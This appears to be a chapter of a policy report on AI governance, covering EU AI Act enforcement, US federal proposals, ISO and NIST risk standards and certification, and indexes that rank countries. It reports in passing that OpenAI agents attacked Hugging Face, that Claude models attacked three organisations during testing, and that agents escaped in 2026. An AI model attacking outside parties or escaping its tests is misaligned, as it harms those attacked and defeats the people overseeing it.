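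Timing could cause another dispute. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the Act's duties already applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. It may find it easier to rely on failures that continued after that date, such as not updating a risk assessment that the attack had shown to be wrong.

### What a legal finding would establish

If the Commission found that OpenAI had failed to assess the risks of testing its agents, the finding would be strong evidence that OpenAI's risk management had been inadequate for that activity. It would be much weaker evidence about the safeguards on models the public uses. It could also be out of date by the time the Commission published it, since OpenAI has already tightened its rules for training and internal use.

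If the Commission dropped the case, what that showed about the companies' safeguards would depend on its reasons. If it concluded that the Act doesn't cover research, it would not have judged the safeguards at all. If it examined the evidence and found no breach, that would count in the companies' favour. But since each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, the Commission might have decided only that the companies' reasoning was defensible, and another expert could still consider the risk too high.

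A fine in California would show only that a company had broken a promise, failed to report something or misled the public. Companies with strict frameworks have more promises to break, so the number of fines would be a poor way to compare companies. If Anthropic received two fines and a company with a vague framework received none, Anthropic might still be safer.

### Proposals for a federal law

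Congress has not yet passed a law for evaluating company frameworks, but the federal government has intervened in individual releases. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and wants Congress to set clear rules for when the government can restrict or pause a model.

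Each of the three leading developers had also published a blueprint for federal legislation by then. ARI argued that no existing law or proposal required a company's safety practices to address its risks adequately. This describes the state laws fairly, but the EU's rules come closer to such a requirement than ARI suggests.

ARI proposes that the government should have the final say over safety standards and that independent assurers should verify compliance. These assurers would do more than an Illinois auditor, because they would confirm that specific systems are safe as well as audit a company's general practices. ARI thinks too few private firms are qualified to do this now, so the government would have to do the work at first. It could gradually hand the work to private firms it had approved, but would keep the power to step in if they failed.

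Government licensing would help prevent lenient audits, because an auditor that ignored obvious dangers could lose its licence. But licensing would not be enough if companies could choose their own auditor. If four of five licensed auditors would reject a model's safeguards and the fifth would accept them, the company could hire the fifth, unless the regulator assigned the auditor or the standard left less room for disagreement. Licensing also does little good without a standard for acceptable risk.

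Amodei's later proposal for legislation and the voluntary White House commitment also rely on outside checks. The voluntary commitment is the easiest to introduce, but a company could withdraw from it just when an audit was about to go badly.

A weak federal law could make matters worse if it replaced the state laws. Illinois will let companies follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules require audits that are at least roughly as strict. Congress could override that condition. ARI therefore wants state laws on frontier AI to stay in place under any federal law that falls short of ARI's minimum conditions.

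## What does meeting an AI risk management standard prove?

An auditor needs criteria to audit against. If a company's own framework is too weak or vague, the obvious alternative is a published standard that many organisations share. Several standards for AI risk management now exist, and a company can get a certificate for meeting one. The certificate is good evidence that the company has an organised way of making decisions about risk, but much weaker evidence that the risk is low.

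### Who writes the standards

The main international standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN. Experts draft a text in working groups and try to reach consensus. Each participating country then casts one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of those countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

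The people in the working groups usually influence a standard more than the final vote does. Most are volunteers, so someone else has to pay for their time and travel. A large software company can assign an employee to a committee for years, but a charity with five staff usually can't.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. National bodies vote there too. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that trade unions and consumer groups can take part through European organisations that represent them, but which have no vote. It also reports that in a sample of about 140 people involved, 16 percent came from universities and 9 percent from civil society. The European Commission had seven officials registered with the committee when it described the process to the European Ombudsman, but they can only observe and advise.

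The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency and doesn't hold votes. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains that NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before publication. Sending a comment is much cheaper than sitting on a committee for years, but NIST decides which comments to accept, and it answers to the president.

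### The main documents

| Document | What it contains | Can a company be certified against it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from ISO's general risk standard | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society | No |
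| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Rules for the firms that certify others under 42001, including what their auditors must know | No, it applies to the certifiers |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary guidance for any organisation | No |

NIST organises its guidance into four functions. Larkspur, the hypothetical company with a coding model, would "govern" by deciding who can halt a release. It would "map" the model's uses and the people it might harm, "measure" the risk with hacking tests, and "manage" it by adding filters or restricting access. NIST lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance, so two companies could carry out all four functions and accept very different levels of risk.

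The framework can still have legal effects. In 2025, Texas passed a law that gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company could still consider misinformation, but the revised text would no longer prompt it to. A company's claim to follow the framework will therefore mean little unless the company names the version.

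### How a company gets certified

Suppose Larkspur wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. It first chooses the scope, "development and operation of our public coding model", which leaves out the experimental version without filters.

Larkspur then builds the management system. Its executives approve an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff set criteria for acceptable risk, assess the risks and choose how to treat them. They also assess how the model might affect individuals and society. They compare their safeguards with the standard's list of 38 controls and explain why they left any out. Before bringing in outside auditors, Larkspur audits itself and has its managers review the results.

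Next, the organization hires a certifier. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to private firms, and national accreditation bodies check that those firms are competent. A certifier may not sell consulting on the management systems it certifies, which rules out an arrangement like Arthur Andersen's with Enron, where it was both auditor and consultant. But the client still chooses the certifier and pays its fees.

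The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads Larkspur's documents and decides whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. If nobody had assessed the risks of the latest version, that would probably be a major nonconformity, and Larkspur would have to correct it before getting a certificate. For a minor lapse, such as one missing signature, a plan to fix the problem is usually enough.

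The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter than the original audit and covers part of the system, along with any complaints, major changes and earlier problems. If Larkspur has stopped following its procedures, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. To renew the certificate, Larkspur needs a fuller audit before the three years are up.

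The public normally sees only the certificate and its scope. Larkspur and its certifier keep the detailed findings confidential, so a customer can't tell whether the auditor found no problems or 12 minor ones.

### Why a certified company can accept high risk

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the company decides where to draw the line. In the earlier example, Larkspur's filter left about a 20 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over a billion dollars. If no law set a limit, Larkspur could choose 25 in 1,000. The auditor would find a clear written limit, a documented assessment that the risk was below it, and a manager's signature accepting the residual risk. A competitor with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could receive an identical certificate.

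Larkspur could even fail its own test, raise the limit from 10 to 25 in 1,000, and pass the next audit, as long as it followed its procedure for changing the criteria. A good auditor would ask why the limit changed, but would have little basis for refusing the certificate if the managers had recorded a plausible explanation and considered the people affected.

ISO lets each company set its own risk criteria because the same standard has to work for a hospital, a bank and a video game company, and no single limit would suit all three. Following the standard also has a practical benefit, since a company that assesses its risks every year is more likely to notice a new one. But anyone relying on the certificate to judge safety would also need to know the company's risk criteria, which the company doesn't have to publish.

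### Why the EU wanted its own standards

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded in 2024 that the ISO documents didn't fit the EU's AI Act well enough to be adopted for it. One problem was that ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The ISO documents also focus on how an organisation runs, whereas the Act regulates individual AI systems. And much of the ISO guidance was too general for a regulator to check whether it had been followed.

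Suppose a company's hiring tool unfairly rejects 2,000 qualified applicants a year. If one in 1,000 of them sues and each case costs €50,000, the company expects to lose €100,000. A large firm might regard that as a minor risk to its objectives. Under the Act, the company has to consider what happens to all 2,000 applicants.

The contrast is less sharp in practice because ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how. The company in the example would have to write down what happens to the applicants, but it could then decide that the harm was acceptable under its own criteria.

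The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write European standards. These mainly support the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

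The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering how a provider documents its work and controls an AI system throughout its life. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance, so the standard helps a company organise its work to meet the law. Meeting it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. A provider would need to show separately that its AI system was accurate, secure and fair enough.

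CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a separate draft, addresses safety more directly. It responds to the Commission's request for a continuous process to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and went to national members for comment in May 2026. Under the Act, the provider must judge that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are acceptable. Compliance therefore still depends on the provider's judgment, but that judgment concerns harm to people, and a regulator can challenge it.

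Even full compliance with the EU AI Act doesn't prove that a system is safe, and legislators evidently expected this. Article 82 lets national authorities require changes to a high-risk system that meets all the Act's requirements but still endangers people.

### Late standards and postponed rules

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The first to be finished, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest are further behind. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the AI committee and 35 in development, but many of these don't directly support the Act.

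The draft on cybersecurity went out for comment about eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. The draft on logging, which covers how AI systems record their operation, was more than 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027.

EU legislators responded by postponing the high-risk rules, which would have applied from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved most of them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement doesn't affect frontier model developers' duties, which the Commission started enforcing in August 2026.

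The new schedule is still tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard appears on time and takes as long to gain legal effect, companies will have about three months to apply it before the high-risk rules begin. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gave itself more time and should have reduced the Act's demands. Extra time helps if standards were the main obstacle, but not if companies would find the requirements too heavy even with good standards.

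CEN and CENELEC have also changed their procedures to develop standards faster. If national members approve a draft when it first goes out for comment, the two bodies can publish it without the usual final vote. They then leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. A standard might therefore gain legal force before anyone fixed a serious gap that a reviewer had found.

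### Crosswalks and what they lose

A company that sells in several countries may have to deal with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act at once. To avoid repeating work, it can use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document with those of another. NIST has published several, including one for ISO/IEC 42001.

A crosswalk might match these three requirements about acceptable risk:

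| Document | Requirement | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Determine and document the organisation's risk tolerance | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Organisations that want a certificate |
| EU AI Act | Judge that the remaining risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights is acceptable | Providers of high-risk systems, once the postponed rules apply |

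The match would let the company with the hiring tool keep all its evidence in one file. But suppose the file contains a memo saying only that the company will tolerate two discrimination lawsuits a year. The memo might meet the NIST requirement, because it documents a risk tolerance. A certifier might also accept it if the company had separately assessed the effects on applicants. The memo wouldn't satisfy the AI Act, because it sets a limit on lawsuits but none on harm to applicants.

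A tick in a crosswalk does not show this difference, or how strictly anyone checks the requirement. A company can assess itself against NIST's framework in an afternoon. Crosswalks are useful for finding where evidence might be, but they are a poor way to show that a company which meets one framework also meets another.

### Should private bodies write rules about rights?

Standards bodies have long handled technical questions such as how strong a ladder must be. An AI standard may have to address how much a hiring tool's error rates can differ between men and women, which is partly a political question. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, called delegating such policymaking to a private body "deeply problematic" (Euronews, 2025).

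Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and other large companies are pushing for light standards that could make the Act largely ineffective, while civil society is outnumbered and underfunded. Outsiders can't easily check this because the drafting is mostly secret. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential.

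The European Commission replied that standards bodies have filled in the technical details of EU product law since 1985. It reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have included small companies and societal groups. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts.

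These safeguards are real but limited. The Commission can reject a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Rejection would cause further delay, which puts pressure on the Commission to accept a mediocre standard. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked which organisations the committee's experts worked for, the Commission said it held no documents showing this, which makes it hard for the Commission to judge the balance of interests for itself.

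The strongest argument for industry's role is that people who build AI systems know which tests work and which requirements are impossible to meet, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. This doesn't justify the secrecy, though. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and for that reason the European Ombudsman raised the lack of public agendas and minutes as a significant issue. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In October, the Commission had proposed broader reforms to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Adding small companies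 would dilute the influence of the largest ones but wouldn't do much for workers or consumers.

### Frontier risks and reputation

None of these standards was designed mainly for frontier AI. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, and the European standards cover specific high-risk uses. The EU relies on its Code of Practice for the most capable models, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

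NIST published its framework in January 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. An anonymous guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, rates the framework's coverage of "rogue agents" as "none". That is only one unofficial reading, and a company could address such agents under the framework's four general functions. But the framework would give the company little help in deciding which tests to run or when to stop.

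Slow procedures make it harder to keep standards current. The EU took more than three years to go from its request to its first harmonised AI standard, far longer than a test like Cybench stays useful. A rule that a named person must approve each release stays useful for longer. Standards bodies could therefore leave test scores and thresholds to documents that experts can update quickly, though someone would still have to choose the experts.

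Companies also use certificates for marketing. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and in 2026 its Claude models attacked three organisations during testing. The attacks are a good reason not to treat a certificate as a safety rating, though they don't show that the certifier made a mistake, since the tests may have been outside the certificate's scope.

### Does certification improve outcomes?

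Many companies pay attention to the standards. In a survey of business leaders for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 36 percent said ISO/IEC 42001 had influenced how they approach responsible AI, and 33 percent named NIST's framework. The EU's data protection law was named most often, by 60 percent. The survey excluded China. It also measured influence rather than certification, so far fewer companies may hold certificates.

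A quarter of the respondents also said that their responsible AI policies had led to fewer incidents, but the survey's other answers give some reason for doubt. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. These figures don't prove that the policies failed, because companies may have used more AI in 2025 or become better at noticing problems. They also concern policies in general rather than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, and there is not yet good evidence on whether that certification makes AI safer.

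Older management standards have a mixed record. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American factories certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel found that those adopting ISO 9001, the quality standard, were more likely to survive and grew faster, but their total injury costs did not fall. That roughly fits the idea that a management system helps a company pursue its existing goals. Both studies had to try to correct for the possibility that well-run companies are more likely to seek certification.

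An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about whether auditors report accurately. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI companies still choose and pay their own certifiers. The auditors in Gujarat also had a legal pollution limit to check against, whereas a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 usually sets its own limits.

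## How are countries' AI governance frameworks assessed?

There are three main ways to assess whether governments are setting and enforcing good rules for AI. Researchers score many countries in an index, public auditors and legislators examine their own government's work, and legal scholars compare what different countries' laws require.

### Four assessments of countries

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development, so it counts patents, data centres and investment as well as laws. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on whether governments protect human rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group, sorts countries into five tiers by how well their policies fit democratic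 values. Its director presented the latest results in May 2026 (Rotenberg, 2026, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*).

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, assesses countries' readiness without ranking them. It describes its assessment as a "diagnostic tool" for finding gaps, which it then helps governments to fill (UNESCO, 2025).

| | AGILE Index 2025 | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | AI and Democratic Values Index 2026 | UNESCO readiness assessment |
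|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Chinese research institutes | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa | Center for AI and Digital Policy | UNESCO, with each government |
| Countries | 40 | 135 | 90 | Under way in more than 70 |
| What it covers | 43 indicators of AI development, governance environment, policy instruments and "effectiveness" | 38 indicators of AI policy, civil society and wider conditions | 12 metrics, such as having an independent AI agency | Law, society, education and science, the economy, infrastructure |
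| Main evidence | Research and incident databases, opinion surveys, policy documents | A survey completed by a researcher in each country, plus outside datasets | Legal texts and official actions | Research and consultations in each country |
| Main result | China first, United States second | Norway first, with an average score of about 35 out of 100 | Six countries in the top tier, United States in the third | A separate list of gaps for each country |

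The indexes go out of date quickly. Adams and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 30 September 2025, before New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier AI. A national index can also miss state laws, although *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that these laws may have helped the United States in one prominent ranking.

### India in all four

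Adams and colleagues ranked India fairly high, at 46th of 135 countries with a score of 42. But Zeng and colleagues put it among their "Foundation Seekers", the group with relatively low scores on everything. Rotenberg places it in the fourth of five tiers, alongside China and Russia.

India's standing varies partly because the indexes compare it with different countries. Adams and colleagues included dozens of poor countries with hardly any AI policy, so an average performance looks better there than among the 40 countries in the AGILE Index. Zeng and colleagues also adjust many of the AGILE Index's figures for population or national income. India has a large share of the world's AI research and programmers, but these totals look smaller when divided by its 1.4 billion people. The AI and Democratic Values Index doesn't count research or programmers, and gives countries credit for things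 like endorsing international agreements, consulting the public and making algorithms transparent.

UNESCO's report on India, launched in February 2026, draws on consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. It credits India with a strong talent base but finds that the country's mix of general laws, sector standards and voluntary guidelines is still evolving. Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness* reports that those consulted wanted a clearer review of gaps in regulation. UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* lists priorities including stronger legal and ethical oversight and better coordination between the central government and the states.

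An Indian official would probably learn more from this report than from any of the three rankings. But India's technology ministry helped produce it, so it is less independent than the rankings.

### How the builders affect the ranking

China's position varies even more than India's. The AGILE Index ranked it first, Adams and colleagues ranked it 42nd, and Rotenberg placed it in the fourth tier. Two Chinese government programmes funded the AGILE Index, and the index's chief scientist, Yi Zeng, sits on a national AI governance committee.

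Zeng and colleagues say the United States lost first place to China mainly because it repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, while China's policies stayed stable. Two other assessments suggest that bias alone does not explain China's rank. Rotenberg, whose organisation is very critical of China, also cites the repeal as a reason for downgrading the United States. Another Chinese index put the United States ahead of China in July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

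The choice of indicators probably matters more. The Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigned for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and one of its 12 metrics is whether a country has endorsed that treaty. In the index by Adams and colleagues, AI policy makes up 60 percent of the score, civil society's involvement 10 percent, and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law, low-carbon energy and access to public information 30 percent. The United States and China almost tied on AI policy, with 51.1 and 50.9. The United States finished ten points ahead overall mainly because it scored 73 on enabling conditions and China scored 49. The overall ranking would therefore mislead someone who only wanted to compare the two countries' AI policies.

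Adams and colleagues also lower a country's score if they find credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, such as social scoring or some kinds of biometric surveillance. They found such evidence in 35 countries. The published scores imply the same 10 percent deduction for China and the Netherlands. Without it, the Netherlands would have ranked first instead of Norway.

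The two governments' conduct was probably not equally bad. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the deduction may not capture the scale of abuses, and that a country that commits serious violations can still score fairly well. They also recognise that abuses are easier to find in open countries. A government that jails journalists may therefore lose fewer points than one that publishes its mistakes.

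### What public auditors have found

Unlike the people who build indexes, public auditors can usually see internal records and question officials. They also look at one programme at a time, so their findings are more detailed but don't produce a ranking.

In December 2024, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the agencies' first assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems. None of the assessments measured both how much harm a risk could do and how likely it was. Without both measurements, the agencies could not properly match safeguards to risks. The agencies noted that they had only 90 days. The auditors mainly blamed incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which agreed to improve it. A month later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required the assessments.

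Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a report in March 2024. It found that 37 percent were using AI but only 21 percent had a strategy for it. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee looked at the public register where departments are supposed to describe the algorithms they use. The register had only 33 entries in January 2025, almost a year after the government required central departments to use it. The government broadly accepted the committee's recommendations.

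Adams and colleagues ranked Britain seventh in the world and found that only 18 percent of countries require governments to disclose their algorithms. Assessments of Britain can validly differ depending on what they measure. A researcher who records whether a disclosure rule exists will give Britain credit for having one, while a committee that counts the entries made under the rule will give it much less credit.

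Those British reviews concerned the government's own use of AI. The House of Commons science committee examined the regulation of AI companies in May 2024. It called the £10 million set aside to help regulators "clearly insufficient" and worried about suggestions that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some models before release. The Labour government that took office in July said it would legislate for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

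Also in May 2024, the European Court of Auditors criticised how the European Commission had coordinated and monitored investment in AI. It found the EU's investment targets vague and out of date, and the Commission largely accepted its recommendations. The audit covered industrial policy and was published before the AI Act came into force, so it provides almost no evidence about how well the EU controls AI risks.

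An audit office can't force a government to act, though its findings can embarrass it. It also usually judges officials against the goals their own government has set, so a government with modest goals can get a good report.

### Comparing laws

Legal scholars often compare countries by choosing a problem and examining how each legal system deals with it. This avoids the mistake of comparing only AI-specific statutes. Canada's main AI bill never became law, for example, but its privacy commissioner has investigated OpenAI under older legislation. Rotenberg cites that investigation as one reason for putting Canada in the top tier.

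Adams and colleagues describe how two countries outside the usual comparison of Europe, China and the United States let people challenge important decisions made about them by computers. The Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code lets people object to an automated decision and appeal to a regulator or a court. Ethiopia's data protection law lets them ask for a human to intervene and contest a decision made solely by an automated system, and it requires employers to tell their staff about such systems. An index might give both countries a point for having a binding right, while a lawyer would also ask how long an appeal takes, who has to prove what, and whether anyone has ever won one.

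Studies of this kind can also show that two governments have different goals. In 2023, Huw Roberts and colleagues compared the AI strategies of China and the EU and found that China mainly emphasised innovation, with a newer interest in spreading prosperity, while the EU emphasised fundamental rights. They also suggested what each could learn from the other, which is more useful to a legislator than a score. But a study of legal texts and strategies can't establish how officials behave, and few scholars know more than two or three legal systems well enough to compare them.

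### Counting policies instead of harm

The central weakness of all these methods is that they mostly measure what governments have written, set up or spent. Very few measure whether AI does less harm as a result. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), for example, states that the index does not directly assess whether policies work or how AI systems affect people's rights.

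Adams and colleagues try to get beyond documents by looking for evidence that governments have acted on them. Where a country had a framework for a given topic, they found such evidence in 55 percent of cases. But the evidence was often a training course or workshop, which they found in 70 countries. Such training is better than nothing, but it does not prove that a framework protects people. Only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation.

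Binding laws can also be a misleading measure of protection. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which a country's protection on some topic became legally enforceable between the two editions of their index, and they attribute 51 of these to the EU's AI Act and related EU rules. The EU has since postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules, so some countries may have received credit for protections that do not yet apply.

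The AGILE Index's "effectiveness" section measures public awareness of AI, willingness to use it, women's share of researchers, open models and the number of research papers. Some of these could rise while harm gets worse. Zeng and colleagues report that people in poorer countries tend to trust AI more, which raises those countries' scores. Trust is a good sign only if the systems deserve it. The World Economic Forum's article about the index, *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), acknowledges that some countries have strong strategy documents and weak enforcement.

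### What an outcome measure would need

Researchers would need a reliable count of harmful incidents to find out whether a national framework reduces harm, but existing counts differ enormously. One database cited in Stanford's 2026 AI Index recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to AI News. Zeng and colleagues used a monitor run by the OECD and reported that incidents rose by about 4,000 in 2024, or 104 percent. That implies a total of nearly 8,000 for the year, more than 30 times the database's 2024 count. The OECD monitor collects cases automatically from news reports, so its count partly reflects how much journalists write about AI.

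Some harms are rarely counted. Stanford HAI reports that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy or explainability.

A researcher would also need a comparison case, because AI use is growing everywhere. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 100 to 150 a year in a country with a new AI law, and from 100 to 200 in a similar country without one. The law seems to have prevented 50 incidents a year, a quarter of the 200 expected without it.

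That conclusion depends on what share of incidents get recorded, because the same published figures are consistent with two other outcomes. Suppose both countries started by recording half of their incidents. If the law made companies report more, so that three-quarters are now recorded, the true number stayed at 200 while the other country's rose to 400, and the law prevented half of the expected harm. If companies instead hid incidents to avoid fines, so that only 37.5 percent are now recorded, the true number rose to 400 in both countries and the law prevented no harm.

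It can also take a long time to see whether a law works, especially if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. If a law cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from 90 to 95 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the law worked. Researchers would have to measure more frequent warning signs, such as AI agents escaping from tests, and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe.

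Good comparison cases may also be hard to find. If Anthropic improved its safeguards because of EU law and sold the same model in Brazil, Brazilians would benefit too. Comparing the EU with Brazil might then show no difference, even though the law had improved safeguards in both.

A few studies have examined the effects of AI rules, but none shows that a national framework reduced serious harm. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing Italian programmers with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased. The study has a clear comparison group and a definite date, but it measured a drawback of the block. Whether the block achieved its aim of improving Italians' privacy is much harder to measure.

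Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers can decide for themselves that their software isn't covered. State auditors looked at the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. These findings are about compliance, and nobody has shown whether the law has led employers to treat job applicants more fairly.

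### Is it fair to rank countries?

Rich countries do better in most of these rankings. Adams and colleagues gave developed countries an average score of 55 and developing countries 27. Zeng and colleagues also found that scores tend to rise with income per person, though with many exceptions.

Robert Opp and Vilas Dhar, who each wrote a foreword for Adams and colleagues, disagree about why countries score low. Opp, of the United Nations Development Programme, says low scores often reflect a lack of money, infrastructure and trained staff, and shouldn't be read as a lack of ambition. Dhar, whose foundation has paid for some of UNESCO's assessments, thinks the main shortage is bargaining power. A government that depends on foreign companies for its models and computing can write a strict law but may not dare to enforce it. Opp's explanation suggests that training regulators would help a lot,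 while Dhar's suggests that countries would do better to negotiate with the companies together.

Whether the ranking is unfair depends on its purpose. An index of how well people are protected should not make allowances for limited resources, because someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm suffers the same harm even if the regulator was short of staff. An index of how hard governments are trying should compare countries with similar resources. On that basis, the Kyrgyz Republic is more impressive than its 31st place suggests, since it finished ahead of South Korea, New Zealand and Singapore.

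Strong enabling conditions can also hide a lack of policy effort. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy but still finished above Tajikistan and Uganda, which both had some AI policy, because its general institutions scored better.

Countries also disagree about what good governance is. A government that puts social stability first will object to an index that rewards public participation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy puts "democratic values" in its index's name, so readers can tell which values it rewards much more easily than they could from a title like "AI governance".

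The rankings are also unfair because countries differ in their exposure to frontier AI. Norway leads the index by Adams and colleagues but has no leading frontier developer to supervise, while the United States has several. None of the three indexes has a separate indicator for whether a government can test a frontier model before release or stop a dangerous one. A country such as Norway could therefore govern the AI it has well and rank first without being ready for the problems that OpenAI's escaped agents caused in 2026.

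### Do strict laws produce careful companies?

Strict national regulation does not seem to guarantee that companies are more careful. Mistral is based in France, which Adams and colleagues ranked fourth in the world, and it has to comply with the EU's AI Act. Yet it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index.

This is weak evidence that the Act doesn't work. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute finished collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on frontier models. Mistral was also the only European company in the index. One company's rating can show that a strict national framework does not guarantee a good rating, but not what that rating would have been without the law.

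By contrast, regulation does seem to have affected the Chinese companies. The institute's reviewers remarked that these companies' ratings largely reflected regulation in China rather than the companies' own initiatives. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both beat Meta on current harms but failed on risk assessment. That is roughly what one would expect if the law had raised standards on the subjects it covers and companies had done little beyond it. But DeepSeek operates under the same national rules and did no better than Meta on current harms, so regulation can't be the whole explanation.

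Companies under the same government can score very differently. Anthropic scored two points more than xAI, although both are American. The gap between the American average of 1.78 and the Chinese average of 0.74 was about half as large. Nine companies from three places are too few to separate the effect of a country's laws from the effects of a company's size, leaders or willingness to answer surveys.

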